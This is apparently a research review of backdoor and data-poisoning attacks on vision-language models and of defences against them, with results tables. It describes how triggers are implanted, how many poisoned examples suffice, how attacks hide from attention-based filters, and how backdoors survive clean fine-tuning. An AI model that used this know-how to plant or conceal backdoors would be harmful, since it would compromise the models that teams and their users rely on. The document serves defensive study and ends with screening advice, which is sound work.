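| Language model and connector | 99.3 | 95.5 | 97.1 | 64.8 | 59.5 | 75.2 |
| All | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 77.1 | 98.4 | 75.2 |
| Language model and connector, LoRA | 99.5 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 82.3 | 93.6 | 74.0 |
| All, LoRA | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 21.1 | 99.9 | 72.4 |

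Freezing most of the model doesn't prevent a backdoor. Training only the vision encoder was enough to make the frozen language model refuse. Compared with training only the language model, it worked better for making one picture look like another and worse for changing a particular word.

LoRA was no safer than full fine-tuning, and it lowered ordinary accuracy slightly more. When LoRA was used to train the whole model, the rate of concept replacement was low, but this result is hard to interpret because the model also made the substitution on 12.8% of inputs without the trigger.

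Small differences in this table may not mean much. The paper reports a second set of results for the same patch at 5%, apparently also with the language model and connector trained, and some of the success rates differ from those in the table by six or seven points. In the second set, the whole-image wave pattern succeeded 98.8% of the time on refusal, compared with 0% at the lower poisoning rate.

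More training can also make a weak trigger work. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the patch became more effective when the researchers trained the model for up to five epochs, mainly when the goal was to change the text of the answer. It remained unreliable at making the model replace a concept or describe the wrong picture. A trigger that fails after two epochs might therefore work for a team that trains for five or ten.

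Controlling the training process didn't guarantee a better attack. BadToken, which changes the loss and trains the whole model with LoRA, produced refusals 99.9% of the time, about the same as ordinary SFT, but lowered VQA accuracy to 65.6. A team would probably notice a drop that large.

### Keeping captions normal

Captioning attacks existed before today's VLMs. Li, Zhong and colleagues tested one on an older captioning network without a large language model in *Object-Oriented Backdoor Attack Against Image Captioning* (2024). They poisoned 30% of the training data by adding faint noise over the objects in each picture and pairing the pictures with a fixed caption. The attack succeeded on 95% to 98% of the altered test images and reduced normal caption quality only slightly. But the model also gave the attacker's caption to 2% to 5% of ordinary images, which users would soon notice.

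Newer attacks try to hide the change better. In *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024) developed VLOOD for attackers who don't have the model's original training data. They trained the model on 3,000 clean examples from a different dataset and 3,000 poisoned copies, each with a patch in the image and an extra phrase in the caption.

One of VLOOD's two extra loss terms keeps the output on clean images close to the original model's, and the other keeps the rest of a poisoned caption relevant to its image. VLOOD also adjusts the balance between the clean and poisoned parts of the loss during training. Lyu and colleagues tested each addition on BLIP-2, an early VLM, with captions for Flickr8k photographs. Before the attack, the model scored 113.5 on CIDEr.

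| Loss | Attacker's phrase, ordinary images | Attacker's phrase, triggered images | CIDEr, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.7% | 99.9% | 111.9 |
| With the term for clean images | 0.0% | 0.0% | 114.0 |
| With the term for poisoned images | 85.2% | 99.9% | 107.6 |
| With the adjustable balance | 0.0% | 99.9% | 104.0 |
| With all three | 0.0% | 99.9% | 115.0 |

With the ordinary loss, the model added the phrase to most normal captions, which would have exposed the attack. Adding the loss term for clean images prevented this but also removed the backdoor. Only the complete method produced a reliable trigger without lowering the caption score. With the phrase deleted, captions of triggered images scored 110.7, so the model was still describing the picture.

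On VQAv2, VLOOD worked on 98.3% of triggered images, but accuracy on images without the trigger fell from 66.1 to 60.9. Lyu and colleagues found no drop on COCO with BLIP-2, but *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, a later paper that Lyu co-wrote, reports that VLOOD lowered LLaVA-1.5's COCO caption score from 137.8 to 108.3. A team that knows the original model's score could notice this drop, but someone who downloads only the altered model may have nothing to compare it with.

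### Ordinary objects as triggers

An ordinary object used as a trigger can appear in a photograph without the attacker's help, whereas a patch or unusual word has to be added to the input. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* tested such triggers with an attacker who controls training. A separate classifier scored how strongly each training image contained a concept, such as a dog. The researchers added a fixed phrase to the answers for the highest-scoring images and left the images unchanged.

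On LLaVA-1.5, the phrase appeared in 96% to 100% of captions for images that contained the concept, depending on the dataset. On OKVQA, the attack succeeded 98.1% of the time. The attack also lowered the COCO caption score from 137.8 to 118.0 and the OKVQA score from 57.3 to 53.4.

The attack needed more than a few poisoned examples. For one concept on Flickr8k, the success rate rose from 16.7% to 60% when the poisoning rate rose from 1% (about 300 image-caption pairs) to 2% (about 600). Giving the poisoned examples more weight in the loss also raised the success rate, and it damaged ordinary captions less than adding more poisoned examples did. Only a training-level attacker can change this weight directly, because it is the λ in the split loss.

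The paper's other attack makes a model stop calling cats "cats" even though no training caption mentions a cat. The researchers added a layer that represents concepts as separate numbers, found the concepts most closely linked to the word "cat", and trained the model to suppress them. They then removed the layer. On COCO, the altered model avoided the word in 98.9% of the cases where the original model had used it, often writing "dog" or the name of another animal instead. The rate was 70.5% on Flickr30k and 34.1% on Flickr8k, the smallest of the three datasets.

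The training data contained no wrong cat captions, so nobody could find this backdoor by looking for them. But the attacker needs control of the training program, and ordinary test images of cats would reveal the error. The caption score on COCO also fell by 19 points.

### From one fixed answer to many

A typical backdoor connects one trigger to one answer. In *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead tried to teach a model to describe any small picture inserted into a photograph. Each poisoned example paired a photograph containing a small picture with a caption for that picture. The small pictures varied so that the model could learn the general rule. An attacker could then choose a new caption by changing the small picture, without retraining the model.

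Lin and colleagues assume a data-level attacker. They trained LLaVA-1.6 with LoRA for one epoch on about 3,500 examples with a batch size of 128, or only about 27 updates. They tested the model with small pictures that hadn't appeared in training. They also adapted earlier attacks for comparison.

| Attack | Success on trained pairs | Success on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| TrojVLM, with several targets | 97.6% | 0.0% |
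| MTAttack | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| IAG, better version | 98.0% | 49.7% |
| New attack, visible small picture | 97.3% | 92.0% |
| New attack, disguised trigger | 90.6% | 86.0% |

The 92% overstates what the poisoning added. A clean model shown the same visible pictures produced a matching caption 43.3% of the time, since a caption can reasonably mention a picture inside a picture. The disguised triggers, which people and clean models can't easily interpret, are better evidence because they had almost no effect on a clean model but worked 86% of the time on the poisoned one. The test counted a caption as successful if its meaning was similar enough to the target, even if the wording differed.

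This study also includes a control that *BackdoorVLM* lacks, a model fine-tuned without poison. The clean model scored 60.18 on GQA, and the two poisoned models scored 60.12 and 60.45. Differences on MME were small and went in both directions, so these ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the poisoning.

The backdoor probably took so few updates because the model could already describe pictures, and training only had to teach it which picture to describe. A backdoor that requires a new skill might need many more examples.

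### Does the number or the share matter?

Most VLM studies report poisoning as a percentage of the training data, which suggests that adding clean data makes an attack harder. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on text models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data poisoned so that a trigger would make the models write gibberish. They trained the larger models on more text, as is usual.

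The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, which made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. It didn't work with 100 documents. The number of poisoned documents needed therefore stayed roughly constant, while their share of the training tokens fell by a factor of about 20.

The same study also tested fine-tuning, which is closer to SFT on a VLM. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when they contained a trigger. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. The pattern was similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. However, they added one refusal of a harmful request for each poisoned example, so the contrast between triggered and untriggered requests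 grew with the amount of poison.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean examples can make a backdoor stronger. They told Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that mentioned Michael. The lists contained no German. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users to the training data, the tuned model answered in German on 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

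Longer training doesn't explain the change, because the model still never answered in German after the same number of updates on the poisoned lists alone. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model can't at first tell whether the German goes with the name or with the task of writing numbers. Clean lists show that the task occurs without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. They describe the strength of the backdoor, L, with a simple statistical model:

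L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q · n_c))

Here nₚ and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent the model's resistance to linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. The paper uses illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03, and adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises L to 0.76. With the same clean data but only 200 poisoned examples, L is 0.12, so extra clean data can't make up for having too few poisoned examples.

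Qwen3-8B also needed a minimum number of poisoned lists, about 500 when there were 100,000 clean ones. Once the average batch contained less than one poisoned example, adding more clean data weakened the backdoor again. Unrelated clean data usually didn't help. The formula can't explain every result, since another model learned the behaviour from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data.

Clarke and colleagues found the same effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, so it isn't limited to text. One of their language models, Gemma-3-4b, also accepts images, but they trained and tested it only on text. *BackdoorVLM*'s clean captions and questions resemble many of its poisoned ones, so the clean ones may have helped the model identify the trigger. The examples with only half of a combined trigger are a clearer case, because they taught the model that the text part alone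 wasn't enough.

For VLMs, nobody seems to have varied the number and the share separately. When *BackdoorVLM* went from 200 to 1,000 poisoned examples, both increased. The same is true of a test by Zhang and colleagues, who trained LLaVA-1.5's connector on 3,000 question-answer pairs with different amounts of poison:

| Poisoned examples | Share | Patch | Faint overlay | Nearly invisible pattern |
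|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 50% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| 300 | 10% | 98.8% | 92.6% | 37.1% |
| 30 | 1% | 100.0% | 87.5% | 57.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Zhang and colleagues' patch worked perfectly with 30 poisoned examples, while *BackdoorVLM*'s mostly failed with 200 at the same 1% share, so neither the number nor the share can explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues always put the patch in the same place, used training examples from only one task, and trained only the connector. Any of these could have made the trigger easier to learn. The nearly invisible pattern worked better with 30 examples than with 300, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs.

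A low poisoning rate is therefore weak evidence that a large dataset is safe. If 250 examples were enough to poison a VLM, they would make up less than 0.04% of LLaVA-1.5's fine-tuning mixture. The minimum could be much lower or higher than 250, depending on the trigger and the behaviour.

### How the tests differ from practice

Most of these VLM experiments use open models with three to eight billion parameters and a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of examples. The experiments don't show how many poisoned examples would survive the filtering and mixing that precede a large developer's SFT, or how the reinforcement learning that often follows would change the effect of poisoning. Souly and colleagues also leave open how later training changes that effect in text models.

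The triggers are also artificial. Researchers usually add a patch or pattern to the image file, so the trigger reaches the model almost exactly as it did in training. The appearance of a sticker on a real street would change with distance, angle and light. Triggers based on ordinary objects avoid this problem but give an attacker less control over when the behaviour appears.

The target answers are also artificial, often a fixed sentence that makes successful attacks easy to count. An attacker trying to get damaged products past an inspection system would want an ordinary answer such as "no defects", which would be harder to notice in the training data. It might also be harder to teach, because the same answer appears with many clean images. None of these experiments measured how many poisoned examples this would take.

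## Tests of defences against poisoned fine-tuning

A team can screen examples before training, train in a way that makes triggers harder to learn, repair the finished model, or check inputs while the model is in use. In published tests, the best methods often cut attack success from above 80% to below 5%, with little harm to captions or answers. However, researchers have mostly tested these methods against attacks that were not designed to evade them.

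### Screening examples before training

In *Backdoor Cleaning without External Guidance in MLLM Fine-tuning*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2025) use the model's own attention to find poisoned examples. Their method, BYE, first fine-tunes the model on the suspect data, so the model learns any backdoor in it. BYE then runs the model on every training example and records how the first answer token's attention is spread over the T visual tokens. If a₁ to a_T are the shares, which add up to 1, the entropy is:

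H = −(a₁ · log a₁ + a₂ · log a₂ + … + a_T · log a_T)

Attention has an entropy of 6.36 when spread evenly over LLaVA-1.5's 576 visual tokens, and 1.39 when spread evenly over only four tokens around a small patch. BYE selects the layers where the examples form two clearly separate groups, averages the entropy over those layers, and discards the low-entropy group. Fine-tuning is then repeated on the remaining examples, which brings total compute to about twice that of ordinary SFT.

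In one test, the researchers trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with LoRA on 10,000 captioned Flickr30k photographs. They put a black square in the centre of 10% of the photographs and changed those captions to "Backdoor Attack!" The attack succeeded on 82.8% of test images with the square when the training data was not screened, and on 1.4% when BYE screened it. CIDEr on normal images fell only from 71.0 to 70.6 with screening. The reported precision and recall imply that BYE removed about 800 of the 1,000 poisoned examples and only about 35 of the 9,000 clean ones. Discarding a random 20% of the data instead left the attack success rate at 81.5%.

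About 200 poisoned examples therefore stayed in the training set, yet the attack almost always failed. The patch probably drew little attention in these examples, so the model may not have learned the trigger well from them.

BYE works less well when the trigger is a faint overlay on the whole image, because attention then has no small area to concentrate on. *TCAP* (Liu, Fang and Cong, 2026) instead measures how each attention head divides its attention among the system text (standing instructions and formatting markers), the image and the question. A trigger sharply changes these shares in a few heads in the later layers. TCAP picks the ten heads whose attention to the system text best separates a small, unusual group of examples from the rest, then combines the heads' votes on each example.

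The researchers compared the two filters on COCO images with one-sentence captions, using an overlay trigger and a poisoning rate of 10%:

| Model | Attack success, no defence | With BYE | With TCAP | CIDEr, no defence | With BYE | With TCAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 90.2% | 54.1% | 0.2% | 65.4 | 60.9 | 61.2 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 92.8% | 94.1% | 3.4% | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.5% | 87.4% | 0.0% | 62.6 | 65.1 | 65.9 |

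BYE also had trouble with ordinary patches on newer models. On Qwen3-VL with science questions, it found nearly all the poisoned examples, but only 14.5% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. It would have discarded about 65% of the clean data. TCAP found 95.7% of the poisoned examples, and 97.2% of those it flagged were poisoned.

TCAP can also detect text triggers. On all three models, it stopped an attack that used "Hello!" as the trigger. When the trigger was a particular sentence structure, the attack still worked 23.9% of the time on InternVL2.5.

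A defender would have to choose TCAP's settings without knowing the attack, and some settings strongly affect how well it detects poisoned examples. Against a faint wave pattern, its F1 score for finding them was 89.7 with ten heads, 62.1 with eight and 1.4 with six. Liu and colleagues tested poisoning rates only from 5% to 20%, though many attacks work at 1%. On LLaVA-NeXT, precision against the wave pattern fell from 98.8% at a 10% rate to 81.2% at 5%, so lower rates may cause more false alarms.

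Both filters were tested on poisoned examples that all had the answer "Backdoor Attack!", which a simple count of repeated answers would have found. Neither filter uses the training answers, so both might also catch poisoned examples with ordinary-looking answers, but these tests don't show that.

### Training that resists triggers

Xun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs*, change the training instead of the data. They argue that learned triggers depend on exact patterns and cause unusually strong activations in the connector. Their method, RobustIT, makes an altered copy of each image by changing its colours or flipping it, and an altered prompt by dropping words or using synonyms. It then penalises differences between the originals and the copies:

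loss = ordinary loss + α · (‖H(x) − H(x′)‖² + ‖E(t) − E(t′)‖²)

Here x and x′ are the two images, t and t′ are the two prompts, H is the connector's output and E is the text embedding. RobustIT also switches off the half of the connector's channels with the strongest average activation.

The researchers tested seven attacks at a poisoning rate of 1% on Otter, an assistant with a one-billion-parameter language model. These are some of the results on Flickr30k:

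| Attack | Attack success, ordinary SFT | With RobustIT | CIDEr, ordinary SFT | With RobustIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.1 | 54.1 |
| Corner patch | 13.9% | 0.0% | 35.9 | 38.2 |
| Faint overlay | 90.6% | 0.8% | 34.5 | 38.7 |
| Image and text trigger | 97.2% | 3.4% | 38.9 | 41.3 |

Training took about 14% longer. In a separate test on COCO, the attack success rate was 81.9% without a defence, 8.0% with only the limit on activations, 3.3% with only the altered copies, and 0.6% with both.

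The caption scores are harder to trust. RobustIT raised CIDEr by 18 points without poison, but by only a few points in most poisoned runs. Changing 1% of the examples shouldn't make that much difference, so the score of 54.1 may come from an unusually good run or a change in caption style.

Xun and colleagues measured normal performance only on captioning. Flipping could do more harm in question answering, because it trains the connector to give similar features to an image and its mirror image. Reading text or telling left from right requires distinguishing the two.

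### Repairing a finished model

A team that downloads a fine-tuned model may have no training data to screen. *EntropyScan* (2026) uses the entropy of visual attention to detect backdoored models rather than individual poisoned examples. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues try to remove the backdoor from the weights.

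Their method, OrthoPurify, subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones to get the change, ΔW. A standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, splits this change into directions and ranks them by size. The defender also fine-tunes the original model briefly on clean examples and compares the main directions of the two changes. In tests on LLaVA-1.5, most directions in the backdoored model were within 30 degrees of the clean ones, but one was always more than 70 degrees away. OrthoPurify removes any direction more than 50 degrees away:

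W_repaired = W_tuned − ΔW · D · Dᵀ

The columns of D are the directions it removes. Two training steps of eight examples each were enough to identify almost the same directions as a fully trained clean model did.

For the main tests, the researchers fine-tuned the connectors of LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on 3,000 examples. They used six attacks, each at a poisoning rate high enough to make it effective. They tested captioning on COCO and question answering on VQAv2. They report that OrthoPurify cut attack success to nearly zero and kept or improved normal performance.

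OrthoPurify could mistakenly remove a direction that the model needs for its task. This seems most likely when the defender's clean examples don't resemble that task. The method also requires the original weights. A team with those weights and enough clean task data could instead fine-tune the original model again, so OrthoPurify is most useful when the task data are private or scarce.

### Whether a backdoor survives later fine-tuning

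Teams often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own clean data, which might remove a backdoor without any special method. The clearest measurements of this come from VLMs trained to output robot movements.

*Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes an attacker who publishes a backdoored model for other people to fine-tune. After clean fine-tuning, the attack still succeeded 95.3% of the time on one set of simulated tasks and 79.8% on real robots, compared with 31.7% and 36.6% for an earlier attack, BadVLA. The newer attack survives better because the attacker finds the parts of the model that change least during ordinary fine-tuning and puts the backdoor only there.

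In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), attack success on another robot model fell from 86.4% to 77.4% after 1,000 steps of clean fine-tuning, and to 73.4% after 5,000. Success on normal tasks also fell, from 95.2% to 90.2% after 5,000 steps, so some of the drop in attack success may reflect general damage to the model.

The evidence on captioning models is less direct. Yang and colleagues tested further fine-tuning on clean data and three pruning methods. All four defences left at least 93% of the squared size of the weight change in the directions linked to the backdoor.

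The VLOOD attack includes a loss term that keeps outputs on clean images close to those of the original model. When Lyu and colleagues used this term without their other additions, it removed the backdoor. A defender who has the original model could add the same term, and it may work better than training on clean answers alone. But Lyu and colleagues used it from the start of the attack, so their result doesn't show that it can repair a model that already has a backdoor.

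Fine-tuning can't overwrite a backdoor in a frozen vision encoder, so teams should get any frozen parts from the original developer or check that they match the official release.

### Checking inputs in use

Some defences try to destroy the trigger in each image before the model receives it. One of these, ZIP, cleans images with a denoising process. Rong and colleagues tested it on the same poisoned LLaVA-1.5 captioning model. It cut attack success from 82.8% to 6.6%, but CIDEr fell from 71.0 to 36.9. On science questions, the attack still worked 66.5% of the time, and normal accuracy fell from 91.7% to 80.0%. ZIP has no false alarm rate because it changes every image, with or without a trigger.

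Zhang and colleagues avoid most of this drawback with CleanSight, which intervenes only when an input looks suspicious. They found that visual tokens containing a trigger draw attention away from the text. CleanSight therefore measures the ratio of attention on the image to attention on the text in selected layers. If the ratio is unusual, it removes the visual tokens that receive the most attention. They report that CleanSight preserved normal performance and clearly outperformed methods that alter pixels. A trigger in the prompt would probably escape this check, since there is no reason to expect it to draw attention to the image.

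Simple changes to the image stop some triggers from working. Lin and colleagues found that shrinking and padding an image, or flipping it, cut the success of a basic patch attack from 99.8% to zero. The same changes reduced the success of their own disguised trigger only from 93.5% to about 86%.

### Why methods for image classifiers fit poorly

Many older defences assume that a model chooses from a fixed list of labels. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small image change that would push every input towards a given label, and repeats this for each label. This search is feasible for a classifier with 1,000 labels, but a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has ten billion possible two-token answers, and a caption is much longer. Searching only for image changes would also miss a text trigger.

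Another older method, spectral signatures, looks for poisoned examples that shift the model's internal features in the same direction. This approach makes sense when every poisoned example has the same wrong label. In Lin and colleagues' attack, the target captions vary, so the poisoned examples don't form one tight group.

The team also adapted neural attention distillation, a repair method for image classifiers, to a VLM's vision encoder. Attack success fell only from 92.0% to 89.3%, while accuracy on ordinary GQA questions fell from 60.5% to 57.2%.

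### Attackers who know the defence

Rong and colleagues simulated an attacker who tries to evade BYE by placing several patches in each image to make attention less concentrated. On science questions, the share of poisoned examples BYE found fell from 94.7% to 88.6%, and its precision fell from 98.8% to 78.8%. The attack still succeeded only 1.2% of the time. But this test was too narrow, since TCAP's developers later defeated BYE with an overlay trigger published in 2017.

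The main tests of TCAP, RobustIT and OrthoPurify use existing attacks, none of which was built to evade these defences. An attacker who controls training is the most able to adapt. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* describes an attack on text models that directly changes some attention heads but leaves the overall attention patterns hard to distinguish from those of clean models. An attacker might do the same to a VLM to evade attention-based detectors.

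The defences are also hard to rank because their tests use different models, triggers and poisoning rates. *BackdoorVLM* offers a common set of attacks, but its developers say it lacks good support for testing detection and removal.

### What a team can do now

A team can start by recording each file's source, version and checksum, and checking that any weights that shouldn't have changed exactly match the official release. The defence experiments don't measure how many attacks these checks would prevent.

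Before training, the team can count repeated answers and look at their images. This would quickly expose the fixed phrases that most researchers use in their attacks, but not a wrong "no defects" among thousands of correct ones. The team can also review a random sample. At a poisoning rate of 1%, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned example. If 250 of 665,000 examples are poisoned, the team would have to review about 8,000 for the same chance, which would take 66 hours at 30 seconds each. The reviewer would still have to notice the poison, and these studies didn't measure how often people do.

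The team should also keep a test set that it collected and labelled itself. Backdoored models often get normal scores in experiments, so the test set is more useful for comparing the original and fine-tuned models' answers one by one than for scoring. The team can repeat the comparison with stickers, overlays or odd words added to the inputs, and look for sudden refusals or repeated phrases. This could expose a crude backdoor, such as one that adds its phrase to many captions even when the trigger is absent. Nobody has measured how often this method would find an unknown trigger.

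Tests have measured how often attention filters detect poison, so the filters are worth adding when the data come from outside and a wrong answer could have serious consequences. The team should first run the filter on trusted data, both as is and with triggers planted in 1% or less of the examples, to see how many good examples the filter discards and how much poison it misses.
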